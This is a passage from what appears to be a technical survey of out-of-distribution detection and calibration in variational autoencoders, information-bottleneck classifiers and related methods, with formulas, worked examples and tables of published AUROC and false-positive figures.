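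Demisse also reports that the "information capacity" of the CIFAR-10 codes rose from 628 to 1,760 nats. This measure is an upper bound given by Clapham and colleagues, summed over all dimensions. Both values far exceed the 11.0 nats possible for 60,000 images, so they describe how much information the code could carry rather than how much it does.

To estimate uncertainty, a designer using λ-VAE has two variances for each code, but neither is a posterior variance. The KL term penalises one, which the decoder never receives. The constant δ largely fixes the other, regardless of how much information the data provide about z.

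## Variational autoencoders shown images of a kind they were not trained on

The InfoVAE experiments described so far tested each model on the same kind of image it was trained on. A system that abstains must also recognise when an image is of a different kind. Generative models once seemed well suited to this, because a model that has learned the distribution of its training images should give other images a low likelihood. The system could then reject any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

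### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this rule can fail. They trained Glow, an invertible network that gives exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

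A model trained on clothing images likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing. A model trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10, so the effect is not symmetric. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders showed the same reversal as Glow, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.193 against house numbers for an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. A random house number therefore had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about four times in five.

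Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of the data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Lower variance can raise the likelihood even under a perfect model. Suppose the training data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model has learned it exactly. Inputs with the same mean and a quarter of the variance get a log-likelihood 0.375 nats higher per dimension, or 1,152 nats in total. Yet they are easy to tell apart from the training data, because they lie about 28 units from the centre, while nearly all training inputs lie about 55 units from it.

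Real images behave similarly, and the reversal does not require a deep network. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels, and the Gaussian's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against images of house numbers.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) emphasise that low-level features such as edges dominate the likelihood and are common to different image sets. Their autoencoder, trained on clothing, reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well. These shared features also make reconstruction error an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating this error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

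Researchers still disagree about whether likelihood itself is a poor score or the fitted models are at fault. The Gaussian example shows that likelihood can mislead even when the model is perfect, but it does not show that image models are accurate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes work that attributes the problem to estimation error instead. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. Consistent with this, the likelihood from Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder had an AUROC of 1 against uniform random noise, but only 0.258 against images of a single constant colour. How well likelihood works therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, which an operator rarely knows in advance.

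*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the reversal as rare in tabular data. It remains a problem for images and still motivates new detectors, such as the one in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

### What training leaves undetermined

Rewarding mutual information does not guarantee that the code will be a better guide than the likelihood on unfamiliar inputs. The information term is an average over training inputs, and the other terms of the InfoVAE objective also depend on the encoder only through its output on those inputs. Two encoders that agree on every training input therefore get the same score, even if they differ on other inputs.

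Take the small model from the previous section, whose exact posterior has mean x/2 and variance 0.5. Suppose that every training input lies between −4 and 4, and that three encoders all match the exact posterior in that range. At x = 20 they might differ like this:

| Encoder's behaviour outside the training range | Mean | Variance | KL divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the exact posterior | 10 | 0.5 | 50.1 |
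| Returns to the prior | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Becomes very narrow | 10 | 0.001 | 53.0 |

All three get the same score for every choice of α and λ. Only the encoder that returns to the prior has a variance that grows on the unfamiliar input, and the objective does not favour it. Exact inference would not help, because the exact variance is 0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 20. The variance of a code measures uncertainty about z assuming the model is correct, not whether the input is familiar.

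A likelihood must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so giving more probability to unfamiliar images leaves less for familiar ones. This does not prevent unfamiliar images from receiving higher likelihoods than familiar ones, because a set of images that occupies a tiny volume can have an enormous density and still contain almost no probability. The encoder lacks even this constraint, because q(z|x) integrates to 1 over z separately for each x.

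An information reward can still affect how the encoder treats unfamiliar inputs. A network applies the same weights to every input, so training on familiar images also determines what it does with unfamiliar ones, in a way that depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser. If the encoder in the example could only output a single variance shared by all inputs, a reward of α = 0.9 would lower that variance from 0.5 to 0.09 at x = 20 as well as at x = 0, making the encoder more confident about the unfamiliar input. A more flexible encoder could become either more or less confident about it.

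Published results vary widely for autoencoders trained on clothing and tested on digits. The AUROC of the likelihood is 0.201 according to Xiao and colleagues. It is 0.035 in Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020), *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, and 0.931 in Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. All of these models used the ELBO or a version with a different KL weight, so most of the variation probably comes from the networks, decoders and training details.

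### Scores that replace likelihood

The likelihood regret of Xiao and colleagues makes use of the encoder's freedom outside the training data. For each test image, they keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to raise the ELBO for that image alone. The regret is the size of the improvement. Since the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact posterior, the likelihood cancels:

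regret = KL(q_encoder ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q_adjusted ‖ p(z|x))

Regret therefore measures how wrong the encoder was about one image. At x = 20 in the example, it is 100 nats for the encoder that returns to the prior and 2.6 nats for the one that becomes very narrow. It is zero for the encoder that follows the exact posterior, so the test could not detect unfamiliar images if the encoder stayed accurate everywhere.

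Xiao and colleagues compared regret with several alternatives. One adjusts the likelihood for the image's complexity, measured by its size as a compressed PNG file. Another takes the ratio of the likelihood to that of a background model trained on randomly altered images. With an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Complexity-adjusted likelihood | Background ratio |
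|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.470 |

Regret is the only score here that beats chance in every row, though its results for scenes and faces are too weak for an operator to rely on. Computing it took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood. Adjusting the decoder as well as the encoder reduced the AUROC for house numbers to 0.195, probably because a decoder can overfit to any single image, familiar or not.

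*Resultant* (2024) points out that plain likelihood already works perfectly on some pairs of image sets. Replacing it in such cases can make detection worse, as in the noise row, where the complexity adjustment turns a perfect detector into one that is almost always wrong.

Typicality tests keep the likelihood but flag an image when its value is far from the training average in either direction. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Morningstar and colleagues found that this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.064 to 0.870. Results for autoencoders conflict. Wang, Dai and colleagues obtained 0.81 with a 64-dimensional code and 0.85 with a 512-dimensional one, whereas *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports 0.566 for autoencoders that it describes as performing poorly. When the test pooled five images of the same kind, the AUROC rose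 to 0.998 for house numbers but was only 0.316 for faces. A system that must decide about a single X-ray cannot pool images this way.

Morningstar and colleagues' own method, the density of states estimator, combines five statistics for an autoencoder, including the entropy of the code distribution, its divergence from the prior and the reconstruction quality. It fits a density to the values that these statistics take on training images, and flags an image whose values are improbable. It can therefore use the width of the code without assuming that unfamiliar images make the code wider. On clothing against digits, it raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.998, but on clothing flipped left to right it scored 0.658, no better than the likelihood. Huang, He and Lui (2024) also use an autoencoder's internal statistics in *Inference, Fast and Slow*, and report that these detect unfamiliar images well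 even where the likelihood is unreliable.

Wang, Dai and colleagues predicted each pixel linearly from earlier ones and tested whether the prediction errors were correlated. Without any deep network, this test separated house numbers from CIFAR-10, a standard pair, with an AUROC of 0.95, though it reached only 0.67 on faces. A model's high score on the house-number pair may therefore reflect sensitivity to texture and be weak evidence that the model recognises new content.

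### Autoencoders with explicit uncertainty

Some researchers change the model as well as the score. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), place a posterior distribution over the autoencoder's weights and derive information-theoretic scores from it. Nalisnick and colleagues instead tried averaging over five models, which discards any disagreement among them. A score that uses disagreement can still fail, as Morningstar and colleagues found when they subtracted the variance of the log-likelihood across five Glow models from its mean. The resulting score had an AUROC of only 0.143 for house numbers.

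Ran and colleagues directly constrain how the encoder behaves outside the training data. They add Gaussian noise to training images and train the encoder to give these noisy copies a wide code distribution. The extra loss is the KL divergence from the encoder's output to that wide distribution, and a rescaled version also serves as the detection score. They report an AUROC of 1.000 both for clothing against digits and for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The likelihood scored 0.035 and 0.057 on the same two tests.

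These results are hard to interpret because the stated rule flags an image as unfamiliar when its code distribution is close to the wide target, yet Ran and colleagues also report that unfamiliar images were further from the target than familiar ones. If so, the perfect scores are not evidence that the encoder widened its codes for house numbers. They also acknowledge that Gaussian noise does not capture the unfamiliar inputs of real applications.

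In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) mark out the familiar region of the code space with a Gaussian mixture centred on learned prototypes. They report better detection of unfamiliar inputs than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and a large railway dataset.

### Tests that vary the information in the code

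Literature searches found no direct test of InfoVAE, or of its MMD version, on unfamiliar inputs. Zhao and colleagues measured sample quality, how closely the codes matched the prior, and how useful the codes were for classification, all on familiar data.

Xiao and colleagues come close, because they repeated their experiments with different KL weights. A weight of 0.1 is equivalent to InfoVAE with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROCs were:

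| KL weight | Equivalent α | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.189 | 0.847 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.835 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.194 | 0.866 |
| 10 | −9 | 0.153 | 0.873 |

Changing the KL weight a hundredfold barely affected either score. This is evidence against a large benefit from rewarding mutual information, but the experiment tested only part of the question. Lowering the KL weight also loosens the match between the codes and the prior, whereas Zhao and colleagues recommend enforcing that match strongly. The experiment did not use the variance of the code as a score.

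A close match between codes and prior would not necessarily help, because it controls where familiar images fall in the code space, but unfamiliar images can fall in the same place. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) compared how probable the codes of familiar and unfamiliar images were under an autoencoder's aggregate posterior. The two sets overlapped so much that detecting unfamiliar images was "almost impossible".

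The closest test of an actual information reward uses hierarchical autoencoders, which arrange their codes in layers. Lower layers tend to hold details such as edges, and upper layers the overall content. Havtorn and colleagues compute the ordinary ELBO for an image, then recompute it with the lower codes drawn from the model's prior given the upper codes. A large drop suggests that the upper codes do not describe the image well. This comparison fails if the upper layers have collapsed, because reconstructions from them look much the same whatever the input.

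Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, therefore reward information in the upper layers by training the model to reconstruct each image from those layers alone. They report a significant improvement over earlier methods, but their main comparison combines the reward with a new detection score, so it does not isolate the reward's contribution. The method also depends on how the network extrapolates, because the reward ensures that the upper layers describe familiar images but not that they describe unfamiliar ones badly. In one example with a model trained on clothing, digits reconstructed from the upper layers looked like clothes, and this mismatch made the digits detectable.

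Even in these models, more information in the top layer does not always improve detection. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, kept the total number of code dimensions fixed and varied the ratio of each layer's size to that of the layer below from 0.1 to 0.75. The estimated mutual information between the image and the top layer rose with this ratio. Detection was weakest at 0.1, where the top layer held little information. It was best at 0.75 for models trained on clothing, but at 0.5 for digits and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Williamson and colleagues found these optima by measuring detection on the unfamiliar image sets themselves, so a designer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs to expect could not choose the ratio this way.

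## The variational information bottleneck: penalising mutual information in a classifier

A classifier's code only has to identify the label, whereas an autoencoder's has to describe the whole image. With ten equally common classes, identifying the label takes log 10 = 2.3 nats, far less than the 11.0 nats needed to identify one of 60,000 training images. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, therefore penalises information about the input instead of rewarding it. Its variational version gives a classifier a noisy code, which also provides an uncertainty score that ordinary classifiers lack.

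### The bottleneck objective

Let x be the input, y its label and z the code. The aim is to maximise

I(z;y) − β I(z;x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute either term exactly for a neural network, so training uses a bound on each.

The information about the label equals the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change, minus the uncertainty about the label that remains given the code. A decoder q(y|z), which predicts the label from the code, provides a lower bound:

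I(z;y) ≥ H(y) + E[log q(y|z)]

The gap is the average KL divergence from the true distribution of labels given the code to the decoder's prediction, so a better decoder tightens the bound.

For the information about the input, the decomposition of an autoencoder's average KL term works again, with a learned marginal m(z) in place of the prior. Write e(z|x) for the encoder and e(z) for the aggregate of its code distributions:

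E_x[KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z))] = I(z;x) + KL(e(z) ‖ m(z))

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information. Putting the two bounds together gives an objective that an engineer can train:

E[log q(y|z)] − β E_x[KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z))]

The variational information bottleneck objective is the β-VAE objective, except that the model predicts the label instead of the image. Training also adjusts the marginal, which can move towards the codes. In an autoencoder with a fixed prior, only the codes can adjust.

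The penalty weight β must stay below 1. A code cannot hold more information about the label than about the input, so an empty code is optimal when β is 1 or more. Noisy labels lower this limit. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) work through a case with two equally likely labels and a probability p that noise flips the label. An informative code improves the objective in this case only while β is below (1 − 2p)², which is 0.64 when noise flips 10% of labels. Above that limit the code collapses, as an autoencoder's code does when its KL weight is too high.

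### Entropy and rate

A trained bottleneck classifier yields two scores for each input. The first is the entropy of the prediction obtained by averaging the decoder's output over a few dozen codes drawn from the encoder. This averaging can reduce overconfidence, because an input near a class boundary produces codes on both sides of it. The second is the rate, KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z)), which is large when the input's code falls where training codes were rare.

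A one-dimensional code shows how differently the two behave. Suppose the codes of two equally common classes cluster around −2 and 2, each cluster with variance 1. Suppose also that the marginal and decoder match these clusters exactly, and that the encoder maps every input to a Gaussian with variance 0.1.

| Centre of the input's code distribution | Rate (nats) | Prediction entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
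| 2, the middle of a class | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 0, halfway between the classes | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 8, far beyond either class | 19.4 | 0.00 |

The halfway input is as ambiguous as possible, yet its rate is barely higher than a typical input's. The distant input has a very high rate, but the decoder assigns it to a class with near certainty because it lies further from the boundary than ordinary members of that class.

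The rate can help detect unfamiliar inputs only if the encoder maps them to unusual parts of the latent space. As with InfoVAE, the objective does not require this, and a penalty on input information may even make it less likely by discarding the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

### Fashion-MNIST: calibration and detection

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested both scores on a classifier for Fashion-MNIST clothing images. A convolutional network mapped each image to a three-dimensional Gaussian with full covariance. The marginal was a mixture of 200 such Gaussians, and the decoder was a mixture of five simple classifiers. For comparison, they trained the same convolutional network with an ordinary classification layer on its 128 features. They used no regularisation other than the bottleneck.

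Compressing each image into three numbers barely reduced test accuracy, from 92.9% for the plain network to 92.8% for the bottleneck model. To check calibration, Alemi and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins of equal size and plotted accuracy against confidence. The plain network was overconfident, and the bottleneck model's points lay closer to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. They did not report a calibration error for either model, and the plot covers only familiar test images.

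The unfamiliar inputs were uniform noise, MNIST digits, and clothing images flipped vertically or horizontally. The flips preserve every statistic that does not depend on orientation, which makes them a subtler test than digits. The plain network was also tested with temperature scaling, which divides its raw class scores by a constant, here 100, before converting them to probabilities. The table gives the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, in per cent, so lower is better.

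| Unfamiliar images | Plain network, entropy | Plain network, entropy at temperature 100 | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 79.5 | 0.6 | 43.8 | 9.6 |
| MNIST digits | 78.4 | 41.9 | 63.3 | 27.3 |
| Vertical flips | 64.5 | 38.5 | 45.0 | 34.4 |
| Horizontal flips | 86.7 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 73.0 |

The rate beats the plain network's entropy everywhere, but its advantage over temperature scaling is much less consistent. Temperature scaling is clearly better on noise. On vertical flips it has the higher AUROC, 0.921 against 0.897, although the rate accepts slightly fewer flipped images at this threshold. Temperature scaling also needs no retraining. Alemi and colleagues report that it improved the bottleneck model's detection too, but they give no figures.

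However, a temperature of 100 does not calibrate the probabilities. If the ten raw scores differ by at most 20, the most likely class gets a probability of no more than 12%. The entropy is then close to log 10 − v/(2 × 100²), where v is the variance of the raw scores, so the method in effect ranks images by how spread out their scores are. This ranking works well for finding unfamiliar images but poorly for finding mistakes. On clothing, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.913 to 0.747.

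### Setting an abstention threshold

Turning these figures into a threshold requires knowing whether the "positives" are familiar or unfamiliar images. The published numbers show that they are familiar images, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the system accepts. For noise, the plain network has a false-positive rate of 79.5%, an AUROC of 0.873 and, with familiar images as positives, an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.912. If the false-positive rate had treated unfamiliar images as positives, the first two figures would limit the third to at most about 0.89 for test sets of equal size.

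Suppose an operator sets the rate threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and the system then receives 10,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It escalates 500 of the familiar images. If the unfamiliar images are digits, it also escalates 727 of them and accepts the other 273. If they are horizontally flipped clothes, it escalates 270 and accepts 730. Using the plain network's entropy instead of the rate, it would accept 784 digits or 867 flipped clothes. With temperature scaling, it would accept 419 digits or 771 flipped clothes.

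The operator can choose this threshold using only familiar images, but cannot tell from them whether the system will miss 27% or 73% of unfamiliar inputs.

The poor result on horizontal flips is less alarming than it looks, because passing most of these images is arguably correct for a classifier that should still recognise a mirrored shirt. Alemi and colleagues plotted the rates by class and found that mirrored and original images overlapped heavily, except for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which nearly all face left in the training data. If the system escalated mirrored images of the other seven classes at the usual 5%, it would have to escalate about 78% of the mirrored footwear to reach 27% overall.

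The rate is worse than prediction entropy at detecting the bottleneck model's mistakes on familiar images. The model gets about 720 of the 10,000 familiar images wrong. With a threshold that accepts 95% of its correct answers, the rate also accepts 454 of the 720 errors, whereas entropy accepts 323. The AUROC for this task is 0.847 for the rate and 0.912 for entropy, almost identical to the plain network's 0.913.

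As in the one-dimensional example, this is because errors cluster near class boundaries, which can run through regions full of training codes. Some low-rate clothing images had predictions split evenly between two classes. Conversely, a handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate and a confident prediction. In a version of the model with a two-dimensional code, two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers were among the ten test images with the highest rates, though the model classified both correctly.

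Alemi and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck did not improve error detection because training could have used any signal that clearly separated right from wrong answers on familiar images to get more answers right. Training has no such effect on unfamiliar images, so a useful signal can remain there. A system can apply both scores, each with its own threshold, but two thresholds that each accept 95% of familiar images may together escalate up to 10% of them.

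### The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck

The original objective rewards information about the label and then penalises the same information again, because whatever the code holds about the label it also holds about the input. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, removes the overlap by penalising only the information about the input that the label does not account for:

minimise I(x;z|y) − γ I(y;z)

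Since the code depends on the label only through the input, I(x;z|y) = I(x;z) − I(y;z). The new objective therefore has the same optimum as the old one with β = 1/(1 + γ), but the two are trained with different bounds. Fischer replaces the marginal m(z) with a "backward encoder" b(z|y), which predicts the code from the label, and penalises the average of log e(z|x) − log b(z|y).

For ten balanced classes, an ideal code holds 2.3 nats of information about the image, all of it about the label. The ordinary penalty for this code would be 2.3 nats and Fischer's would be zero, so Fischer's penalty measures a code's surplus information. Fischer calls the ideal "minimum necessary information". When each image has exactly one label, a sufficiently flexible model should reach it at γ = 1, which corresponds to β = 0.5.

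Fischer trained 60 classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, four of each of 15 types, with four-dimensional codes and a range of penalties. At every penalty the conditional version was more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, and at β = 0.5 the estimated information in both kinds of code settled at 2.3 nats, as predicted. Three of the tests used unfamiliar images of the same kinds as the 2018 study, and Fischer reports these false-positive rates at 95% true positives, in per cent:

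| Unfamiliar images | Plain network, entropy | Ordinary bottleneck, β = 0.018, rate | Ordinary bottleneck, β = 0.5, rate | Conditional bottleneck, β = 0.5, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 35.8 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST digits | 59.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| Vertical flips | 66.8 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 0.0 |

For the ordinary bottleneck, a weak penalty gave perfect detection and a strong one missed most of the noise. Fischer concludes that for detection, keeping more information than necessary may do no harm, while keeping too little does. (The next section takes up why a penalty and a reward can both help.)

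Calibration, by contrast, worsened as β fell. With β = 0.5, both kinds of bottleneck ended training only slightly overconfident, but by β = 0.12 they were almost as overconfident as the plain network. Using the ordinary bottleneck therefore meant choosing between good calibration and good detection.

The conditional bottleneck appears to offer both at β = 0.5, but its detection figures contradict one another. A false-positive rate of 0.0 at 95% true positives implies an AUROC of at least 0.95, yet Fischer reports 0.907 for vertical flips. The ordinary bottleneck at β = 0.5 has similar discrepancies. Only the perfect scores at β = 0.018 are consistent across the two measures, and even those are hard to reconcile with the 2018 study, in which detection using the rate missed 34.4% of vertical flips with a similar network. Fischer also trained conditional models on CIFAR-10, the best of which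 reached 97.51% accuracy, and tested their resistance to attack but not their detection performance.

### Detection on larger images

On colour photographs, the ordinary bottleneck did badly. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, added one with an eight-dimensional code and a mixture of ten Gaussians as its marginal to a large CIFAR-10 classifier, and averaged the results over ten runs. It was nearly as accurate as the plain network, at 95.9% against 96.2%, but much worse at detection:

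| Method | AUROC, house numbers (SVHN) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Distance Aware Bottleneck | 0.986 | 0.922 |

Their own method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck, summarises the training set in a codebook of ten Gaussians. Its score is the average KL divergence from the input's code distribution to those Gaussians, weighted towards the nearest. The ordinary bottleneck in the comparison had the same number of Gaussians and the same code size, so neither explains the gap. The difference is in the training. The ordinary version fits its mixture to single codes drawn at random, whereas the new one compares whole code distributions with the codebook and alternates between updating the network, the assignments of images to Gaussians, and the Gaussians themselves. The failure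 on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come more from a poorly fitted marginal than from the penalty itself, though the ordinary bottleneck's results also varied widely between runs.

The same score was good at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.930 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.951 for the ensemble. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Apostolopoulou and colleagues enlarged the codebook to 1,000 entries. For the error test, they also added a loss that pushes misclassified training images away from the codebook, so that distance would reflect mistakes as well as unfamiliarity. This version predicted errors slightly better than an ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.861. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside those classes, the codebook method reached 0.743 and the ensemble 0.642. A score of 0.743 is still modest for a system that must decide about each photograph separately.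 The ensemble also classified more images correctly, 78.4% against 76.1%.

### Calibration in later studies

The evidence on calibration is more favourable, provided the penalty is not too strong. Tavakoli and Bose trained bottleneck classifiers on 5,000 images from each of four sets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at eight penalties from 0.005 to 0.5, with ten runs of each. They compared these with a cheaper method that first trains a network without a penalty, freezes it, and then compresses its output. The expected calibration error averaged 0.051 for the full bottleneck and 0.086 for the cheaper method. (The abstract gives the opposite order for weak penalties, but the tables and text agree on this one.)

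Their strongest penalty shows that low calibration error alone doesn't make a classifier useful. At β = 0.5, the value that worked for Fischer, classifiers trained on all four sets together collapsed, with the rate falling to almost zero and accuracy to 12.6%, close to the 10% of random guessing. Calibration error was also low, because a model that gives every class a probability of about 10% is right about 10% of the time, but an abstaining system built on such a model would escalate every input.

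Calibration under shift has been studied less. *Invariant risk minimisation* is a training method meant to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across several data sources. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports that strengthening an added bottleneck penalty narrowed the gap in calibration between familiar and shifted data on a version of MNIST with coloured digits.

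The most recent test of both properties used language models. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) applied a bottleneck to evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer instead of just a probability. With K answers and evidence eᵢ for answer i, the total strength is S = K + Σeᵢ, and the uncertainty score is K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence. Fine-tuning on small data sets tends to inflate the evidence, and the penalty is meant to limit this.

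In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Llama3-8B on four-option science questions. The penalty lowered calibration error from 0.043 to 0.031 with the original code, and from 0.041 to 0.028 in an independent implementation. It also lowered the error from 0.050 to 0.027 with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

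The penalised model was much worse at detecting unfamiliar questions once a scoring error was corrected. The original code scored questions from ARC, another science test, as if they had five options, although 99.5% have four. Raising K from 4 to 5 while S stays fixed multiplies the uncertainty of every unfamiliar question by 1.25 and leaves the familiar ones unchanged, so the two groups separate even if the model treats them identically. In the original code, the fifth option also added evidence of its own. With the correct count, the penalised model's AUROC on the easier ARC questions dropped from 0.961 to 0.596.

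That low figure may not matter much, since the ARC questions closely resemble the training questions and a model that can answer them has little reason to abstain. Mathematics questions are a fairer test, and there the penalty made detection worse in all three comparisons:

| Model and code | AUROC on mathematics, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original code | 0.918 | 0.865 |
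| Llama3-8B, independent implementation | 0.898 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, independent implementation | 0.881 | 0.717 |

The size of the loss is uncertain because each entry comes from a single training run and the two implementations differ by 0.142 for the same penalised model. The direction of the loss matches Fischer's results for the ordinary bottleneck, where the penalty that improved calibration also weakened detection.

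## Classifiers made to keep more information about their inputs

Fischer's results suggest that a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs better when its features hold more information about the input than it needs to predict the label. Several methods make classifiers keep more of this information, either by rewarding the network for keeping it or by designing the network so that it cannot lose any. These methods are meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a classifier maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones.

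### Feature collapse

Feature collapse can make an unfamiliar input undetectable by any score computed from the features. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first clusters around −2 or 2 depending on the class, and the second is a standard Gaussian independent of the label. A classifier needs only the first, so suppose that is the only feature it computes. The input (2, 8) then has the same feature as (2, 0), the centre of a class. Density, distance to the nearest class and prediction entropy are all functions of that feature, so they make (2, 8) look typical. If the features included the second coordinate, the log-density at (2, 8) would be 32 nats lower than at (2, 0). Later layers cannot recover the second coordinate once an earlier layer has discarded it, because they receive only the earlier layers' outputs.

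Real classifiers show the same effect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because nothing in training required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre relative to their usual spread, had an AUROC of only 0.537.

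Training on a single kind of image may make collapse more likely. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) divides an input into class features and independent "domain features", such as those that mark an image as an X-ray. It proves that a representation that suffices for the label and minimises the bottleneck loss has zero mutual information with the domain features. The proof assumes full compression, which real training may not reach. The mutual information is also defined over the training distribution, so the proof does not strictly show how the network responds to other kinds of image. In practice, though, classifiers trained on medical images wrongly accepted 53% of handwritten digits at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

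### Rewarding or preserving input information

The simplest remedy is to make the network reconstruct its input. MIR, a method from Postels, Blum and colleagues, attaches a decoder to a hidden layer and trains on

classification loss + λ × mean squared reconstruction error

The decoder plays the same role here as the label decoder in the bottleneck. For any decoder q(x|z),

I(x;z) ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x|z)]

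and if q is a Gaussian with fixed variance, log q is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error. Better reconstruction therefore raises a lower bound on the information in the features, and λ sets the size of the reward. The method's inventors regard it as a heuristic.

Contrastive training rewards the same quantity through the kind of matching task that CR-VAE uses. DCU, a contrastively trained classifier, trains first on the matching task alone and then on the task and the labels together. PostNet instead fits a density to each class's features during training and favours features with high entropy, but it becomes unstable with more than about ten feature dimensions.

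Invertible networks keep all the information by construction, at least until the final classification step, because the input can be recovered exactly from any hidden layer. They need as many features as there are input values, and they can be unstable to train. They can also assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, as Glow did with house numbers.

### Preserving distances instead

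Other methods require the features to preserve distances between inputs. A network f satisfies a bi-Lipschitz constraint if, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂ and every pair of inputs,

c₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ c₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower bound prevents collapse because it requires different inputs to have different features. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. DUQ, which scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre, encourages this with a penalty on the network's gradients. SNGP and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the source of DDU, use spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector.

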